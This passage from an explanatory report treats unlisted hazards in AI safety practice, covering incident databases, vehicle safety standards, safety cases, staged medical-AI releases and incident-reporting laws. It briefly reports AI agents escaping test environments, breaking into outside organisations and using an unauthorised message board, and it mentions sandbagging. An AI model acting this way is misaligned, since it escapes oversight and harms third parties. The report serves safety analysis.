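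*RiskNet* (2026), a large collection of AI incidents from the news, has a similar pattern. The largest group, "lack of capability or robustness", contains 19.8 percent of the incidents, and the six largest groups together contain about three-quarters. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed set of labels will assign one to every incident, however surprising the incident was.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that categories overlap, so reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. It also raises the question of whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. Anthropic's July disclosure could count as one misunderstanding, three incidents or six test runs, and any percentage calculated from such data would depend on which count was used.

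### Incidents that never reach a database

The databases are also a skewed sample of what goes wrong. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That is very few for a technology with hundreds of millions of users, so most minor harms, and probably many serious ones, are missing.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues expect public reports to include too many sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfakes of famous people. Slow harms, such as the gradual loss of a skill, are likely to be missing because the databases record single events. Workers and students who use AI against the rules have reason to hide it. Developers also have little incentive to publish problems they find during design and testing, when several of the hazards in this section were found.

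These gaps probably make the earlier lists look better than they are. Reporters and database editors recognise a harm more easily when it already has a name, such as fraud or discrimination. If an AI system causes a new kind of harm, the people affected may not connect it with the system or know what to call it. But strange incidents can also be over-reported, because they make better news stories than ordinary scams.

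Even a break-in can go unnoticed. The earliest of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, and the company began looking for them only after OpenAI published its own case. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations and reached two, neither of which had detected anything.

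## How safety practice provides for hazards that nobody listed

Carmakers and drug companies release products knowing that their lists of hazards are incomplete. They estimate how much risk the unlisted hazards could add and keep checking that estimate after release. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from how individual products fared, because companies rarely release the same product with and without such precautions.

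### Driving situations that nobody has thought of

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with cars that endanger people even though no part has broken. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), it covers danger caused by an incomplete specification or by the limits of the technology, such as a sensor with too short a range. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the car would behave dangerously in them. The two dangerous examples below are robotaxi crashes that Koopman and Widen describe, though which row each belonged in depends on what the company knew at the time.

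| | The car copes | The car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the scenario | The car follows an ordinary bus | A fire engine with its siren on crosses against a red light |
| Engineers haven't thought of it | An odd vehicle appears, and the car happens to handle it well | A long bus bends in the middle, and the car ignores its rear half |

Engineers test known scenarios one by one and search for unknown ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how they add each dangerous scenario they find to the known ones. They can't individually test scenarios they haven't found, so they have to use statistical tests to show that the risk from those scenarios is low enough. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls this explicit treatment of unknown and unsafe scenarios the novel part of the standard.

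"Unknown" here means unknown to the engineers, so the bottom row can include hazards that other people know well, such as the jaywalkers Uber's test drivers routinely met.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the number of scenarios in a class is also a poor guide to risk. A team could find 99 of 100 unknown dangerous scenarios and still have most of the risk left if the last one occurs every rainy evening. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but no way to determine how many dangerous scenarios exist or how likely they are.

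Manufacturers must therefore keep monitoring their cars after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that this includes checking whether their original estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. Koopman and Widen criticize the standard for still presuming that engineers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. Monitoring may prove that presumption wrong, but only after the cars are on the road.

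### Indicators that an assumption has failed

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case and to monitor whether it remains true. They monitor it with safety performance indicators, each of which links a measurement and a threshold to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

For example, the prescription assistant's safety case might include the claim that staff weigh a child again whenever the assistant asks for a new measurement. The scales are at the other end of the corridor, so a weight entered within 30 seconds of the request can't have come from them. Suppose the hospital's limit for weights entered that quickly is 2 percent, and its records show 31 percent. The hospital then knows that the claim is false, without waiting for an overdose or having to predict whether the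 cause would be a short-staffed ward, broken scales or a sleeping child.

This is a leading indicator, because it can give a warning before anyone is hurt. A count of overdoses would be a lagging one. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Some failures are visible only across many vehicles. If a safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within that allowance or the start of a trend. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) advises looking at the history of the whole fleet to tell the difference.

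An indicator can also stay within its threshold while the claim is false, and a large safety case contains too many claims to monitor them all. Ratiu and colleagues propose a further alarm that goes off when a loss occurs without warning from any of the more detailed indicators. At the hospital, it would go off if a patient came to harm while the figures for weights, allergies and doctors' checks all looked normal. That would be good evidence of a gap in the list, although someone would first have to notice the harm and connect it with the assistant. Ratiu and colleagues consider the approach promising, but write that its limitations and the challenges of using it at scale are not well studied.

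### Recording doubts in a safety argument

A safety case splits its main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Ratiu and colleagues add "challenge claims", which are reasons a claim might be false. Engineers then look for evidence that supports the challenge. For the claim that doctors catch wrong drafts, a challenge might be that doctors stop reading the drafts after six months. The hospital could test this challenge by measuring how long doctors spend on a draft before they sign.

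A challenge can also be about how the team looked for hazards. "We interviewed only the day shift" is a valid doubt about the hazard log, and an engineer can record it without knowing about a specific missed hazard, such as weights in pounds. If the team can't resolve the doubt before release, it can leave it in the safety case with the name of the person who accepted it. Recording a doubt doesn't make the system safer, and a safety case that includes its writers' doubts may look weaker than one that leaves them out.

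Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about when work on a safety case for a frontier model should start. In many industries, engineers identify hazards early in development and update the safety case until the system is retired. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that developers of frontier AI mostly begin the safety case when the model is finished, then argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft, they write, are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests are only one step.

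One influential framework, by Clymer and others, covers catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only above that threshold, and who decides. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks focus mainly on what models can do and on tendencies such as sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). To widen the search for hazards, they describe techniques such as HAZID, a structured brainstorming exercise held early in a project to identify what could start an accident and which controls already exist.

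A developer could reply that it makes sense to study the worst outcomes first. Some critics would drop safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who argues that the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development.

A broader search for hazards would still leave a gap in a safety case. In one illustrative case, the main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the supporting argument covers two hazardous events (dangerous weapons knowledge and deception by the model). Even a case that examined 200 hazards would need a further claim that nothing else could cause a catastrophe. This claim is like the statement in obstacle analysis that nothing else can stop an aircraft's wheels from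 turning.

A hospital that builds its assistant on someone else's model has less information to work with. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could use in their own safety cases. Developers don't currently provide one, so the hospital can't see what the developer was unsure about.

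### What 500 patients can show

Another way to deal with unlisted hazards is to start with a few users and add more if nothing goes wrong. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
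- Up to the 500th patient, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives slightly different details, such as one physician in the first stage.)

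Suppose the first 500 patients come through without serious harm. The harm rate may still be above zero, because a rare harm can easily fail to appear in 500 cases. If each patient has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that n patients all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

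n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 patients it gives 3/500, or about 1 in 167. If the company then treated 10,000 people, up to 60 serious harms would be consistent with seeing none among the 500.

| Patients without a serious harm | Highest plausible rate | Chance of missing a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
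|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 90% |
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 61% |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 | 29% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

Drug companies use the same rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller already on sale, set its sample size at 1,250 patients partly because finding no liver problems in that many would put the rate below 1 in 417. The rule also shows why test driving can prove little about rare crashes. A developer would need 300 million miles without a death to show by driving alone that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, and strictly speaking would have to start again after every major software update.

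The Utah figure also makes the system look somewhat better than it should. Physicians checked the first 100 prescriptions before any patient used them, so if the 500 patients include those 100, the system handled only 400 on its own. Three divided by 400 is about 1 in 133.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. According to ABC News, the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, which is long enough to see a rash but not a harm that takes a year to develop. In the third stage, physicians learn of an unreported harm only through the 10 percent sample. If ten patients had unreported harms, the sample would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time.

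Agreement with physicians is a useful check on ordinary mistakes. A system whose true rate of agreement was 90 percent would have only about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. But physicians also can't object to a hazard they don't know about, so this target does little to reveal unknowable hazards.

An earlier pilot in Utah suggests that supervision early in a staged release can expose problems the original plan missed. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. A presentation by the State of Utah describes changes made during the pilot, including removing one drug from the list and clarifying the process for certain others. These changes don't show whether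 any patient would otherwise have been hurt.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. At that point a medical practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own.

The pilot also shows that a staged release doesn't replace consultation. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), an obvious stakeholder, complained that it had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more, and the department's vetting process now includes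 a working group from the board.

### Reporting flaws and incidents

The users of a widely used product will find problems that its developers missed, but the developers learn of these only if the reports reach them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and some accepted only certain kinds of problem. Google, for instance, defined four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three in its vulnerability programme.

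Narrow categories are a particular problem for unlisted hazards, because the person who finds one may not see a form that fits it. Longpre and colleagues built a form, also called FLARE-AI, that accepts any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident in any AI system. It has six required fields and can send one report to several developers and databases, which helps when the same flaw affects many models. Security researchers tried it on real flaws they had found earlier, which tested whether people can use the form but not whether it will lead developers to fix more flaws.

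New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report some incidents themselves. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the law's main terms, including fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and compares it with California's SB 53.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
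| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 days for a death, or 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 |

The EU also has a separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must already report serious incidents without undue delay.

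These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic didn't look for its models' April break-in until July, so even a 24-hour deadline would have produced no report in the spring. The thresholds also leave out many early warnings. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. A strange message between two agents would rarely qualify, although reporting it might help another developer find the same hazard.

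### Harms that must not happen even once

Indicators, staged releases and incident reports all depend on something going wrong in a small way first. Waiting to learn from the first failure is too late if that failure could kill thousands of people.

This objection is especially strong against staged release. Staged release works for acne treatments because one prescription can hurt only one patient, so a trial with 100 patients can hurt at most 100 people. The number of people an AI agent with internet access can hurt has no such limit, and a handful of Anthropic's test runs affected three outside organisations.

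Ordinary risk assessment also fails here. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. Even a negligible probability then produces an infinite risk. They recommend the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop adding precautions when the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. But this doesn't really solve the problem, because no cost is grossly out of proportion to reducing an infinite risk.

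A better approach is to limit what the system can do. For example, an infusion pump that holds only 10 millilitres limits an overdose whatever its cause. Nolla's system can select only from preapproved treatments and can't prescribe oral medicines, so it can't prescribe a dangerous tablet, whatever it misjudges. Developers of more general systems can keep an agent off the internet, give a model only to vetted users, or avoid training it in a dangerous skill.

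Such limits still rest on assumptions, though far fewer than a full list of hazards does. Anthropic wrongly believed its test environment was closed, and OpenAI's models escaped through flaws nobody had known about. A developer therefore has to test the limit and, preferably, add a second one behind it that doesn't depend on the same contractor or software.

Limits also make a system less useful. ICT Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that Doctronic's system passed 28 percent of renewal requests to physicians, and that clinicians considered 69 percent of those referrals appropriate. So about 9 in 100 requests went to a physician unnecessarily. That is a small sacrifice for safety, but a general-purpose chatbot restricted to a short list of approved answers would lose most of its value.

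A precaution can create a hazard of its own. Robotaxis often stop as a precaution when they meet a situation they can't handle. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, some because a car had stopped in the way. In another case, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and stranded a group of robotaxis on a different street.

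Some serious failures do give a warning. OpenAI staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a developer that investigates small surprises may prevent a large one. But nobody can count on such a warning. If a single failure in some use would be intolerable and the developer can't build a limit it trusts, the remaining option is to keep the system out of that use and give up the benefits.
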